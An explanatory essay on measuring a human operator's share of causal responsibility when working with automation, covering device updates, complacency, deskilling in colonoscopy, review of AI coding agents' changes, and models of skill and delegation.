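The physicist Thomas Schreiber identified the general problem in *Measuring Information Transfer* in 2000: mutual information "neither contains dynamical nor directional information". It is the same whichever variable comes first, and it does not reflect how a system moves from one state to the next. Comparing each decision with the previous light would correct the share for the inspector who repeats the last colour. James and colleagues give an example of the same kind of delayed copy, in which the past of one series provides the full 1 bit about the present of the other.

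But a delay alone does not always solve the problem. Schreiber simulated a row of linked units in which influence could pass in only one direction. At one link strength, the row settled into a regular alternation. Neighbouring units then shared 1 bit even with a delay of one step, although no information was passing between them.

Douer and Meyer's general formula allows for many automation variables, and including the previous light as one of them would correctly reduce the share to 0. However, the variables in their model describe how the automation handles one case, from measuring it to selecting an action, and the formula doesn't specify how many earlier cases to include. With the current light and the ten before it, there are 2,048 possible sequences of colours, so a log of 10,000 items would contain about five examples of each on average. Measures that include the past have to deal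 with this shortage of data. Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, describe the earlier model as one for static decisions and offer another for events that change as they unfold.

### Waiting for the share to settle

Douer and Meyer's advice to recalculate the share until it converges works well after a single change. In their 2019 experiment, 60 people used both the weaker and the stronger device, half in each order. Everyone therefore switched devices once and practised with the new one before the measured trials. They found that the order had no significant effect on the measured shares, so the practice trials seem to have been enough for people to adjust.

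The conditions were favourable, though, because the task was very simple, the device did not change again, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right. A factory inspector, by contrast, may never find out about most of the defects that get through. The order in which participants used the devices also influenced some of their opinions. Those with a d′ of 2.3 rated the weaker device's ability at 5.2 out of 7 if they used it first, but at 3.1 if they had already used the stronger one.

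An operator's share of causal responsibility can also settle at a different value than theory predicts. The predicted share for participants with a d′ of 1 who used the stronger device was 12 percent, but their actual share averaged 46 percent because they gave their own judgment too much weight. An analyst therefore cannot use the theoretical value to tell whether people have finished adjusting.

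Each recalculation also needs to use only new data. Suppose the inspector alternates monthly between obeying the light and doing the opposite, and the analyst recalculates the share each month from the whole log so far. The results are 0, 1, 0.92, 1, 0.97, 1 and 0.99. They converge on 1, although the share within each month is 0. With only the latest month's data, the analyst would correctly get 0 each time, but these constant results would not show that the inspector keeps reversing the rule.

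Frequent updates can prevent the share from ever settling. If the supplier changes the device's software every month and the inspector needs six weeks to get used to a new version, the log contains no period in which the inspector has fully adjusted. The analyst might still get similar values in the last week before each update, but they would come from an inspector who is still adjusting.

One could treat the monthly cycle as the stable system and average over many updates. Vu and colleagues consider a similar idea for birdsong, which might look stationary over a much longer recording. They warn that a model on that scale would probably have to include dependence between distant moments, and that estimates lose their usual statistical properties under such dependence.

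When an analyst cannot isolate a stationary period, Douer and Meyer again recommend varying the inputs, but the result depends heavily on which inputs the analyst varies. In the combined log of the inspector who reverses the rule, decisions agree with the light half of the time. If the analyst varies this figure between 40 and 60 percent, the share stays between 0.97 and 1, so it appears stable. The analyst would discover that the share could be 0 only by questioning the assumption that the inspector followed one rule throughout.

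A slow decline is hard to detect because the change each month can be smaller than the error in the monthly estimate. Suppose an inspector gradually relies more on a light that is red for half of the items, so that their agreement with it rises from 80 to 95 percent over two years. The inspector's share of responsibility falls from 0.72 to 0.29, or by about 0.02 a month. If the log contains 200 decisions a month, the standard error of each monthly estimate is about 0.06, three times the monthly change. An analyst who compares each month with the previous one could easily conclude that the share has settled.

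Comparing the first month with the last would reveal the decline. Longer periods would reduce the random error, but each estimate would then pool more of the change. Gohil and colleagues describe the same dilemma for any analysis that moves a window along a record, because the window has to be short enough to detect changes but long enough to give reliable estimates. The pooled share for the full two years would be 0.54, close to the average of the monthly shares but almost twice the inspector's share at the end.

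Rare harms are the most serious problem for the advice, because the operator's share can settle without reflecting how the operator handles them. Suppose an inspector agrees with the light on 90 percent of ordinary items, and the light is red half the time. On one item in a thousand, the device makes a dangerous error, equally often with either colour. At first the inspector overrules all of these errors, but a year later the inspector overrules none. The operator's share moves only from 0.472 to 0.469. Anyone checking for convergence would conclude that nothing had changed, although the inspector had stopped preventing the failures that matter most.

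Looking only at the dangerous cases would avoid this problem, but there may be very few of them. In the dairy control room, a sensor failed about once a month. If the staff or the equipment changed every three months, an analyst would see how the operators responded to only about three failures under each arrangement. Douer and Meyer themselves object that common statistical methods are inadequate for rare malfunctions because there are too few past cases. The same objection applies to an average share that an analyst computes from a log.

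## What happens to the operator's share when the automation is updated?

An update changes the automation on a definite date, so an analyst usually knows where to divide the log. The operator's share after that date depends on what the supplier changed and how far the operator has adapted. Douer and Meyer's two laboratory experiments measured the operator's share with different devices. Each participant used one device and then another, much as the inspector does when the factory buys a better one, although the experiments were not designed to study updates.

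### A more accurate device

In the first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University, most of them engineers, inspected rectangles for defects. They were told that a factory was choosing between two classification devices and asked to try both. The rectangle's position varied between trials so that students couldn't mark the best cutoff by holding a finger to the screen.

Douer and Meyer set the participants' skill by varying how much the lengths of intact and defective items overlapped. This gave half of the participants a d′ of 1 and the other half a d′ of 2.3. The table shows the results for both groups with both devices. The last two columns give the gap, in standard deviations, between the participant's cutoffs after a red light and after a green light. A wider gap means that the participant gave the light more weight.

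| Participant's d′ | Device's d′ | Predicted share | Measured share | Ideal gap | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The switch from the weaker to the stronger device can be treated as an update. The model predicted that it would cut the share of the less skilled participants by 57 percentage points and that of the more skilled ones by 40. The measured shares fell by 31 and 25 points, so the model predicted the direction correctly but overestimated the drop for both groups.

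The device's accuracy affected the measured share more than the participant's skill did. Averaged over the other variable, raising the device's d′ from 1 to 2.3 lowered the share by 28 points, while the same rise in the participant's d′ increased it by 11. If an inspector and a device both improve from a d′ of 1 to 2.3, they remain evenly matched, but by these averages the inspector's share falls from 77 to 60 percent.

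Participants noticed that they were contributing less. On a scale from 1 to 7, the less skilled group rated their own contribution at 4.3 with the weaker device and 2.5 with the stronger one. The more skilled group's ratings fell from 4.9 to 3.9. After rescaling, these ratings closely matched the measured shares. However, Douer and Meyer's analysis suggests that the ratings depended mostly on how good participants thought the device was, and less on their actual contribution. An operator who wrongly believes that an update has improved the automation could therefore report a smaller contribution without working any differently.

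### Why less skilled participants kept too large a share

The model's largest error was for less skilled participants with the stronger device: it predicted a share of 12 percent, but the measured share was 46 percent. The second experiment repeated this condition with other students and found 43 percent, so the error was not peculiar to the first sample.

These participants made extra mistakes because they acted independently of the device. Person and device together had a d′ of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the device alone. Participants would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. They did worse even though they had a reason to try hard, since one person in each group could win 100 shekels and a higher score improved the chance of winning.

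Douer and Meyer conclude that the less skilled participants overestimated their own ability compared with the device's. Yet these participants had noticed the difference between the devices, since participants rated the stronger device's ability at 5.4 out of 7 on average and the weaker one's at 3.9, whatever their own skill. The less skilled group also rated themselves lower than the more skilled group did, at 4.5 against 5.3. They seem to have known roughly how able they and the devices were, but to have given the light less weight than that knowledge warranted.

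Overconfidence among the less skilled may not be the whole explanation, because people seem to give too little weight to decision aids in general. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* reports an experiment with aids that were 60, 85 or 96 percent reliable. Participants used the worst aid almost optimally and the better ones very inefficiently. Largely ignoring an aid does little harm when the aid is close to guessing, but it does more harm when the aid is good. A later experiment with 127 participants, *Leaving money on the table* (2025), tested whether people also use an aid less efficiently when their own task gets harder. The general finding, according to its subtitle, is that operators use diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful.

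The gaps in the table fit this pattern. Where the ideal gap was 0.7, participants matched it. They fell short by a quarter where it was 1.6, by about a third where it was 1.7, and by almost half where it was 3.9. The shortfall appears in both groups and grows with the weight participants should give the light. A designer who uses the theoretical share to forecast the effect of an upgrade will expect operators to hand over more of the decision than they do. The forecast is likely to be least accurate for the biggest upgrades.

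### A different threshold

A supplier can also change the operator's share by moving the device's threshold. For an inspector with a d′ of 1, the model predicts that a very low threshold on the stronger device raises the share from 12 to 73 percent. The second experiment tested this prediction with 30 students, who used the device at both thresholds. Lowering the threshold reduced the defects the device missed from 13 to 0.4 percent, but increased the intact items it flagged from 13 to 65 percent.

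Changing the threshold alone roughly doubled the participants' measured share, from 43 to 85 percent. A factory could easily make such a change after a customer complains about a missed defect. It would leave more of each decision to the inspector, even though the people who ordered it might think they were giving the machine a bigger role in catching defects.

Participants rated the device's ability at 3.6 out of 7 with the low threshold, instead of 5.9, even though its sensitivity was the same. They responded almost ideally to its red lights but made poor use of its green lights, which were right 99 percent of the time. After a green light, an ideal inspector would reject only items at least 4.6 standard deviations longer than the midpoint between the two average lengths, and such items practically never occur. Participants rejected items from 0.6 standard deviations above the midpoint.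 This mistake had a limited effect on the measured share because only about one light in five was green.

### The first days after an update

Douer and Meyer balanced the order of the devices and set the practice trials apart, so these figures cannot show what happens during the transition, when accidents may well occur.

Suppose the inspector had adapted perfectly to the old device and still uses the old cutoffs on the first day with the new one. The middle column of the following table gives the share for that day, calculated with the model.

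| Update | Share before | First day, old cutoffs | After full adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device's d′ rises from 1 to 2.3, inspector's d′ is 1 | 69% | 57% | 12% |
| Device's d′ rises from 1 to 2.3, inspector's d′ is 2.3 | 87% | 63% | 47% |
| Device's threshold falls as in the second experiment, inspector's d′ is 1 | 12% | 25% | 73% |

The share changes on the first day, even though the inspector treats red and green lights as before. The more accurate device's light matches the inspector's own impression of the item more often, so it predicts the inspector's decisions better. For the skilled inspector, this accounts for 24 points of the share's eventual 40-point fall. A lower share after an upgrade is therefore weak evidence that the operator has started to rely more on the automation. The cutoffs are better evidence. In the first experiment, the actual gap between them was wider with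 the stronger device in both groups, so participants did give its light more weight.

The new threshold lowers accuracy most on the first day. Before the update, the inspector and the device together classify 88 percent of items correctly. This falls to 64 percent while the inspector keeps using the old cutoffs, because the inspector still trusts red lights that are now wrong half the time and scraps 60 percent of the intact items. Once the inspector has fully adapted, accuracy recovers only to 75 percent, because the lower threshold makes the light less useful to this inspector.

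In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with automated advice. The reliability of the advice changed without warning. In one condition it was right 90 percent of the time for the first 40 decisions and 75 percent after that. In others it switched between 95 and 55 percent every 40 decisions, or dropped from 90 to as little as 30 percent and later recovered. After every decision, participants saw whether the advice had been correct and estimated the chance that the next advice would be correct.

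On average, the estimates moved towards the true reliability but never fully caught up with it. The most recent result strongly influenced them. If inspectors learn in the same way, a conspicuous error soon after an update could make them distrust a device that has improved. Inspectors would probably also learn more slowly than the students, who found out the correct answer every time.

Trust may not adjust even that far. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, the automation's initial reliability affected how much participants trusted it, but their trust did not follow later changes in reliability. Their performance did follow those changes, and was better when the automation was more reliable. An analyst who asked operators about their trust before and after an update could therefore miss a change in the joint decisions.

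### When a better device leads to worse decisions

The more accurate device has improved the results so far, but it may not if the operator has learned where the old device makes its mistakes. For example, the inspector's device might classify 90 percent of items correctly, with all its errors on items made of dark plastic. These items are a fifth of the total, and the device classifies only half of them correctly. The inspector has noticed this, judges dark items by eye and gets 90 percent of them right. On all other items, the inspector follows the light. Together, they classify 98 percent of items correctly.

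An update then raises the device's accuracy to 95 percent. It now judges every dark item correctly but gets half of the glossy ones wrong. Glossy items make up a tenth of the total, and none of them are dark. An inspector with the old habits still checks dark items by eye, which leads to errors on 2 percent of all items, and follows the light on glossy ones, which leads to errors on another 5 percent. Joint accuracy falls to 93 percent, although the device has improved. It rises to 99 percent once the inspector learns to check the glossy items and trust the light on dark ones.

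Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, identified this problem and called an update compatible if it fits the user's earlier experience with the system. They found that machine-learning methods of the time did not produce compatible updates in the three high-stakes domains they tested, and proposed adding a penalty for new errors when retraining the system. In the example, such a penalty might have led to an update that also reached 95 percent, but by correcting half of the errors on dark items and adding none elsewhere. The inspector's old habits would then still have produced 98 percent correct decisions. The other update eventually allows 99 percent, so a supplier may have to choose between avoiding a bad first month and getting the best result later.

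Researchers still treat this kind of knowledge as central to working with AI. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of how 240 people revised their expectations of an AI system, notes that effective cooperation depends on what users think the system can do and where they think its errors begin. The ResQu calculation cannot represent these beliefs if it describes the device by a single d′, which summarizes accuracy across all items without distinguishing dark from glossy ones.

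The inspector's share can be misleading just after the update. If half of the items of each kind are defective and all errors are equally common in both directions, the share is 47 percent before the update, 14 percent just after it and 29 percent once the inspector has learned the new pattern. It is lowest when the inspector's outdated habits do the most damage, because the improved device's light now matches the inspector's own judgment of most dark items. In this period, two of every seven errors come from the inspector overruling a correct light, and the other five come from following a wrong light on items where doing so had always been safe before the update. Someone who investigated a failure from this period and saw only the 14 percent might wrongly conclude that the inspector hardly mattered.

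### What operators learn from being told

When a supplier announces an update, operators have a reason to check their habits. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) examines whether people can then tell if the new version is better. The 280 participants trained a simple software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. Five times, participants corrected the agent's moves and the system replaced it with whichever of several ready-made versions best matched the corrections.

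One group received only a text notice and had to accept every update. The other groups first watched the old and new versions side by side and could refuse the new one. Solomon and colleagues had told them that updates could make the agent worse. Some saw the comparison on the board they had just used for their corrections, some on a randomly chosen board, and some on a board where the two versions' scores differed most.

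When an update made the agent worse across the full set of boards, participants who compared the versions on the familiar board recognised this only 42 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for those who saw the board where the versions differed most. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so asking users whether they found an explanation helpful would not have revealed that the familiar board was less effective.

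The notice-only group ended up with the worst agents, averaging 8.1, compared with 9.8 for the group that saw the greatest difference. This comparison does not isolate the effect of information, because the notice-only group also could not refuse bad updates. In that group, about a third of the updates failed to improve the agent across the boards. Participants may also have been unusually optimistic, since the updates responded to their own corrections. They were not experts and were doing a toy task, and an inspector with years of experience might notice a decline sooner.

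The content of an update notice matters more to the operator's share than whether a notice is sent. An inspector told that the device now misses 0.4 percent of defects and flags 65 percent of intact items can work out how far to trust each colour. A notice of "improved defect detection" would also be true, but it could encourage the inspector to trust red lights more even though they have become less reliable.

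### A new role with the same device

An update can also change the operator's job. The factory might connect the device to the conveyor belt so that it rejects items by itself, and ask the inspector to reverse its mistakes. Time pressure aside, the original ResQu model gives the inspector the same share whether the device advises or acts by itself, but people in Saad and Meyer's experiment tended to contribute less when they supervised the automation than when it only advised them.

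Saad and Meyer adapted an existing model of the human contribution to account for this context, and participants' behaviour generally matched its predictions. If supervising made the ideal inspector from the earlier example overrule the device half as often, the inspector's share would fall from 12 to 7 percent.

Outsiders also seem to hold people less responsible when the automation does more. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 participants read about a fictional human reviewer who made a legal decision with AI. They held the reviewer most responsible when the AI only supplied information. But the reviewer's authority and opportunities to intervene also differed between scenarios, so it is unclear whether these or the AI's role mattered. The study also measured opinions about responsibility, which can differ widely from the calculated share, as with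 the managers at the dairy.

Driver assistance has similarly changed the role of many drivers from controlling the car to monitoring a system that controls it. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that this happened through the sale of the technology, not through legal, ethical or design deliberation. Drivers now supervise complex and often opaque systems without thorough training or a clear definition of their role. If nobody has defined the new role, drivers may adopt it at different times, and we can't tell from the date of the software update when a particular driver switched from driving to supervising.

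## What happens when the operator learns, grows complacent or loses skill?

Operators also change while the automation stays the same. After a year of working with one device, the inspector may have become better at spotting defects, learned which items the device gets wrong, stopped looking closely, or lost the ability to judge items without it. These changes can happen together, and they affect the operator's share of causal responsibility in different ways.

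### Which way the share moves

The ResQu model predicts that the operator's share rises with skill. For an ideal inspector with the stronger device, it rises from 12 to 47 percent as the inspector's d′ increases from 1 to 2.3. But this prediction assumes inspectors know they have improved. Suppose the inspector's impressions of the items become more precise, but the inspector still overrules the light only when an item looks extremely long or short. Precise impressions are rarely that extreme, so the share would fall from 12 percent to below 1 percent.

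Learning more about the automation's errors can raise or lower the operator's share. In the experiment, less skilled participants gave the stronger device too little weight and had a share of 46 percent. Learning how much better the device was would have brought their share closer to 12 percent. An inspector who follows every light has a share of 0. If this inspector discovers that the device fails on dark plastic, as in the earlier example, and starts judging dark items by eye, the share rises to 47 percent and joint accuracy rises from 90 to 98 percent.

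When an operator becomes less vigilant or loses skill, their causal responsibility can rise or fall, depending on what they do instead of looking carefully. The following table, calculated with the model, starts from a skilled inspector who uses the stronger device well. As before, 40 percent of the items are defective.

| Inspector | Operator's share | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled and attentive (d′ = 2.3) | 47% | 93% |
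| Follows the light without looking at half of the items | 28% | 90% |
| Accepts half of the items without looking at them or the light | 75% | 77% |
| Loses skill (d′ = 1) without noticing | 80% | 78% |
| Loses skill (d′ = 1) and gives the light more weight | 12% | 88% |

An inattentive inspector's share of causal responsibility falls if they rely more on the light, but rises if they let items through whatever colour the light shows, because their decisions then depend less on it.

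Losing skill lowers the inspector's share of causal responsibility only if the inspector notices the loss. A less skilled inspector who trusts their judgment as much as before overrules the light on 24 percent of items instead of 10 percent, and is wrong about seven times in ten when doing so. The inspector and the device together then do worse than the device would alone. A rise or fall in the share therefore doesn't prove that an operator has become more attentive or complacent. To tell the four changes apart, an analyst also needs to know how well the operator performs without the automation and how carefully they check its output.

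### Do experienced users check less?

Some of the most detailed recent records of checking come from software development, where AI agents write code and people decide whether to accept it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by agents on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half, while requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less so, and the rest did not change.

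The reviewers also commented less on specific lines of code, averaging 1.01 comments per review in the earliest tenth of reviews and 0.79 in the latest tenth. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most tended to reduce their comments most. Yu and colleagues think this pattern fits habituation better than justified trust, since a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agents could approve more code while inspecting it as closely as before.

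The study is observational, and better code from the agents would produce much the same pattern, because reviewers would have less to comment on and more reason to approve. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality over time, and suppliers updated all four agents during the study period. They found that the size of the proposed changes stayed about the same, and that approvals of human-written code in the same repositories fell while approvals of agents' code rose. These opposite trends in approvals make general leniency an unlikely explanation, but they do not rule out improvement in the agents.

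Approving actions is also only one way to supervise an agent. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks for permission before it acts by default, but users can let it proceed automatically and interrupt it when necessary. According to Anthropic usage data reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users who had completed about 750 sessions.

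The same users interrupted more often as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when needed. These data are also observational, and users who go on to complete hundreds of sessions may have worked differently from the start.

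*SWE-chat* (2026), another collection of real coding sessions, does not show the same rise. Users interrupted Claude Code at a rate of 3.5 to 5.2 percent, which was stable over time. They corrected the agent far more often after it had finished, following about 46 percent of prompts, so counting only interruptions would miss most of their interventions.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 25.2 percent of the software practitioners surveyed reported that their attention to agents was limited or had declined over time. In interviews, several said they skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because it was too long or took too much effort. One said that following it too closely turned the user into "more of a maintainer of AI". These answers suggest that some of the change is in attention and not just in how people choose to supervise, though they don't measure how many errors these users miss.

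Checking less can also be reasonable. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, points out that as an AI becomes more reliable, each check catches fewer errors but takes the same effort. If an agent that used to fail on one task in ten now fails on one in a hundred, a user has to check ten times as many tasks to find one failure. A user who checks less for this reason may still be fully able to find the errors.

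None of these figures measures an operator's share of causal responsibility. An agent that submits code for review always recommends accepting it. If the log contains only submissions and verdicts, the automation's output never varies and cannot explain any of the reviewer's decisions, so the formula gives a share of 1 however carelessly the reviewer works. If a user approves everything automatically and never interrupts, the user's action never varies either, and the formula gives no value. An analyst would need more detail about the agent's output, such as which flaws each piece of code contained, to find out whether the users' influence had changed.

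### Does unaided skill decline?

A person who does worse when the automation is switched off may just be missing a useful tool rather than have lost any skill, as Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues explain in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026). To detect a loss of skill, researchers have to compare people's unaided work before and after a period of using the automation, ideally alongside a comparison group that never used it.

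The best-known evidence of this kind comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. The tool was then active only on some days, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from before and after its introduction.

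In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 unaided examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

On days when the AI was active, the detection rate was 25.3 percent. This was about 3 points higher than the unaided rate in the same months, which suggests that the AI improves detection. But it was 3 points lower than the unaided rate before the AI was introduced, which suggests the opposite, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some earlier trials overestimated the benefit of AI because using it had already weakened the doctors' unaided performance.

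However, the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each patient, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the inspections took. The centres with the highest initial rates saw the largest falls, which could be partly regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

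Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time alone could not explain the result, because the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a period. For the same reason, it is doubtful that three months with an AI tool erased skills built up over an average of 27.6 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when working without AI. That would be a fall in vigilance, which might be much easier to reverse.

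A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the percentage of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
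|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. When they later worked without it, their rate was higher than at the start, but Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting change after adjusting for differences between patients and other factors. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly at any stage.

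This prospective trial had a clearer design than the Polish study, but all the doctors went through the stages in the same order and there was no control group that worked without AI throughout. Its results are also consistent with a loss almost as large as the Polish one, since the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. Three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last stage, too few to show whether any of them had changed.

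*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) covered a longer period. It followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients before the AI arrived continued to improve in the rooms without it. Those with lower initial rates showed no significant change. This study was also observational, and all of the doctors worked in a department that was using AI, so we do not know how much they would have improved if the department had not used it.

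The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. Together, the colonoscopy studies suggest that a rapid, general loss of skill is unlikely, but they do not establish whether smaller losses occur or some doctors are more vulnerable than others.

Beginners who use automation risk never acquiring the skill. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed a classroom experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which students practised mathematics with or without an AI chatbot and then took an exam without one. With an ordinary chatbot, practice scores rose by 14 points out of 100, but exam scores were 5 points lower than in the control group. After correcting for the small number of classrooms, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found that the confidence interval for the exam effect ran from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 1.5,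 so the apparent harm may be due to chance. The improvement during practice remained after the correction, but it did not carry over to the exam.

### How skill and delegation can drive each other

The doctors in the colonoscopy studies could not choose when the AI was active. Many other operators can decide how much work to hand over, and their decisions may depend on how their own work compares with the automation's. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this relationship mathematically.

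In the model, a person faces many similar tasks and delegates some of them to an AI. The person's skill θ ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect expected performance. The delegation level p is the fraction of tasks they hand over. The AI has a fixed skill θₐ. Two equations describe how skill and delegation change over time:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

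In the equation for skill, (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning. People learn from the tasks they do themselves, and they learn faster when they have more room to improve. The term Δpθ represents decay, which increases with the fraction of tasks delegated, p, and the person's current skill, θ. Δ sets the strength of this decay.

In the equation for delegation, (1 − θ)² is the person's expected error and (1 − θₐ)² is the AI's. Delegation grows when the person's error is larger than the AI's and shrinks when it is smaller. κ sets how quickly the person's habits respond. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep θ and p between 0 and 1 and slow their change near those limits.

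If an AI has a skill of 0.5 and the decay strength is 2, a person with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 30 percent of tasks has a learning term of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and a decay term of 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30. Learning exceeds decay, so their skill grows. As soon as it exceeds the AI's, they begin to delegate less, which gives them more practice. They end up with a skill of 1 and delegate nothing.

If the same person delegates 40 percent of tasks, learning falls to 0.30 and decay rises to 0.40. Their skill drops below the AI's, so they delegate more and practise less until their skill reaches 0 and their delegation level reaches 1. Both end states are stable, so someone close to either one will move towards it.

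Between them is a point where learning balances decay and the person performs exactly as well as the AI. Its coordinates are

θ = θₐ and p = (1 − θₐ) / [1 − (1 − Δ)θₐ].

In the example, this gives a skill of 0.5 and a delegation level of 1/3. Mathematicians call such a point a saddle. It lies on a boundary line that runs through all levels of skill. People who start exactly on the line move toward the saddle, but a small shift to either side leads them away from it. People who start with more delegation than the boundary level for their skill eventually lose their skill, and people who start with less eventually perfect it.

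The two outcomes arise only because delegation depends on performance. If a factory fixed the delegation level, skill would settle at the same value, (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp), regardless of its starting level. With 20 percent of tasks delegated (p = 0.2) and a decay strength of 2 (Δ = 2), that value is 0.67.

A better AI enlarges the region that leads to lost skill. If the AI's skill is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the person must reach 0.8 before they begin to delegate less. Until then, they keep handing over more of the tasks they need to practise on. The saddle moves to a skill of 0.8 and a delegation level of 0.11. Since the boundary never slopes downwards as skill increases, a person with a skill of 0.5 must now start with a delegation level of 0.11 or less to avoid losing their skill. The person who delegated 30 percent and would have reached perfection beside the weaker AI now loses their skill.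 Overestimating the AI has a similar effect, because people then delegate according to how well they think it performs.

Huang and Vishnoi also prove that someone who starts with less skill than the AI will eventually perform worse with it than they would have without it, even if the AI helps at first. This result depends on the assumption that a person who does every task alone eventually reaches perfection. If practice leaves people well short of perfection, someone who hands every task to a good AI may perform better permanently. The loss of skill would then matter mainly when the AI fails or is unavailable.

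Huang and Vishnoi intend their model to describe qualitative patterns and have not calibrated it to human behaviour. They suggest estimating its quantities from repeated tasks, some done without AI. The colonoscopy studies can be compared with the model only loosely, because none measured how much the doctors relied on the AI. In the study by Okumura and colleagues, the doctors who were better at detection kept improving, as we would expect from the model. But in Poland, detection rates fell most at the centres where they were initially higher.

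The model also does not compute responsibility, so the operator's share has to be inferred from the level of delegation. That inference is most secure for an inspector who delegates every item by following the light, and so has a share of 0. The infallible inspector from earlier delegates nothing but still has a share of only 55 percent with the stronger device. Between these extremes, the model assumes that a person either does a task alone or hands it over, whereas the inspector sees the light every time and can combine it with their own impression. A delegation level of 30 percent therefore does not translate into any particular share.

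### Operators with the same score

Average results can hide large differences between people and between moments. The reanalysis in *The Belief Update Gate* covered 7,200 decisions in which people saw whether an AI had been right and then stated how likely it was to be right in future. On average, their estimates changed by about half the amount given by a standard statistical rule. But 67.3 percent of the estimates did not change at all, and the rest changed by almost the full amount. People were more likely to revise an estimate after a result that surprised them.

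People who don't change their answer may still have learned something, since they may have rounded their estimate or not bothered to adjust it. Still, a model in which every operator gradually adjusts to the automation may fit the average well but describe few individuals. Pooling different people's decisions can distort the share, just as pooling periods can. If half of the inspectors always obey the light and half flip coins, their combined log gives the same misleading share of 0.81 as the earlier log of one inspector who switched from obeying to flipping a coin.

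Testing each operator without the automation would miss some of the differences that matter. Heydari illustrates this with a simulated task that has 25 equally common types of case. The AI solves 20 types and always fails on the other five. A person starts out knowing 10 of the types the AI can solve and one that it cannot. In one version of the training, the person works from the AI's answers and learns only types the AI can solve. In the other, the person tries every case alone and gets feedback, so they can learn any type.

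Heydari stops both histories when the person knows 17 types, which gives an unaided accuracy of 68 percent. At that point, the person who worked from the AI's answers still knows only one of the five types on which the AI fails, while the person who worked independently knows 2.7 of them on average. A test of unaided accuracy would not show that the person who worked independently is much better at catching the AI's errors.

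To calculate the operator's share in this example, suppose that each case requires a yes or a no, that the AI gives both answers equally often for every type, and that people overrule it only where they know it is wrong. Someone who knows one of the five types overrules the AI in 4 percent of cases and has a share of 24 percent. Someone who knows three of them overrules it in 12 percent and has a share of 53 percent. A calculation based on a single d′ for each person could not distinguish between the two people.

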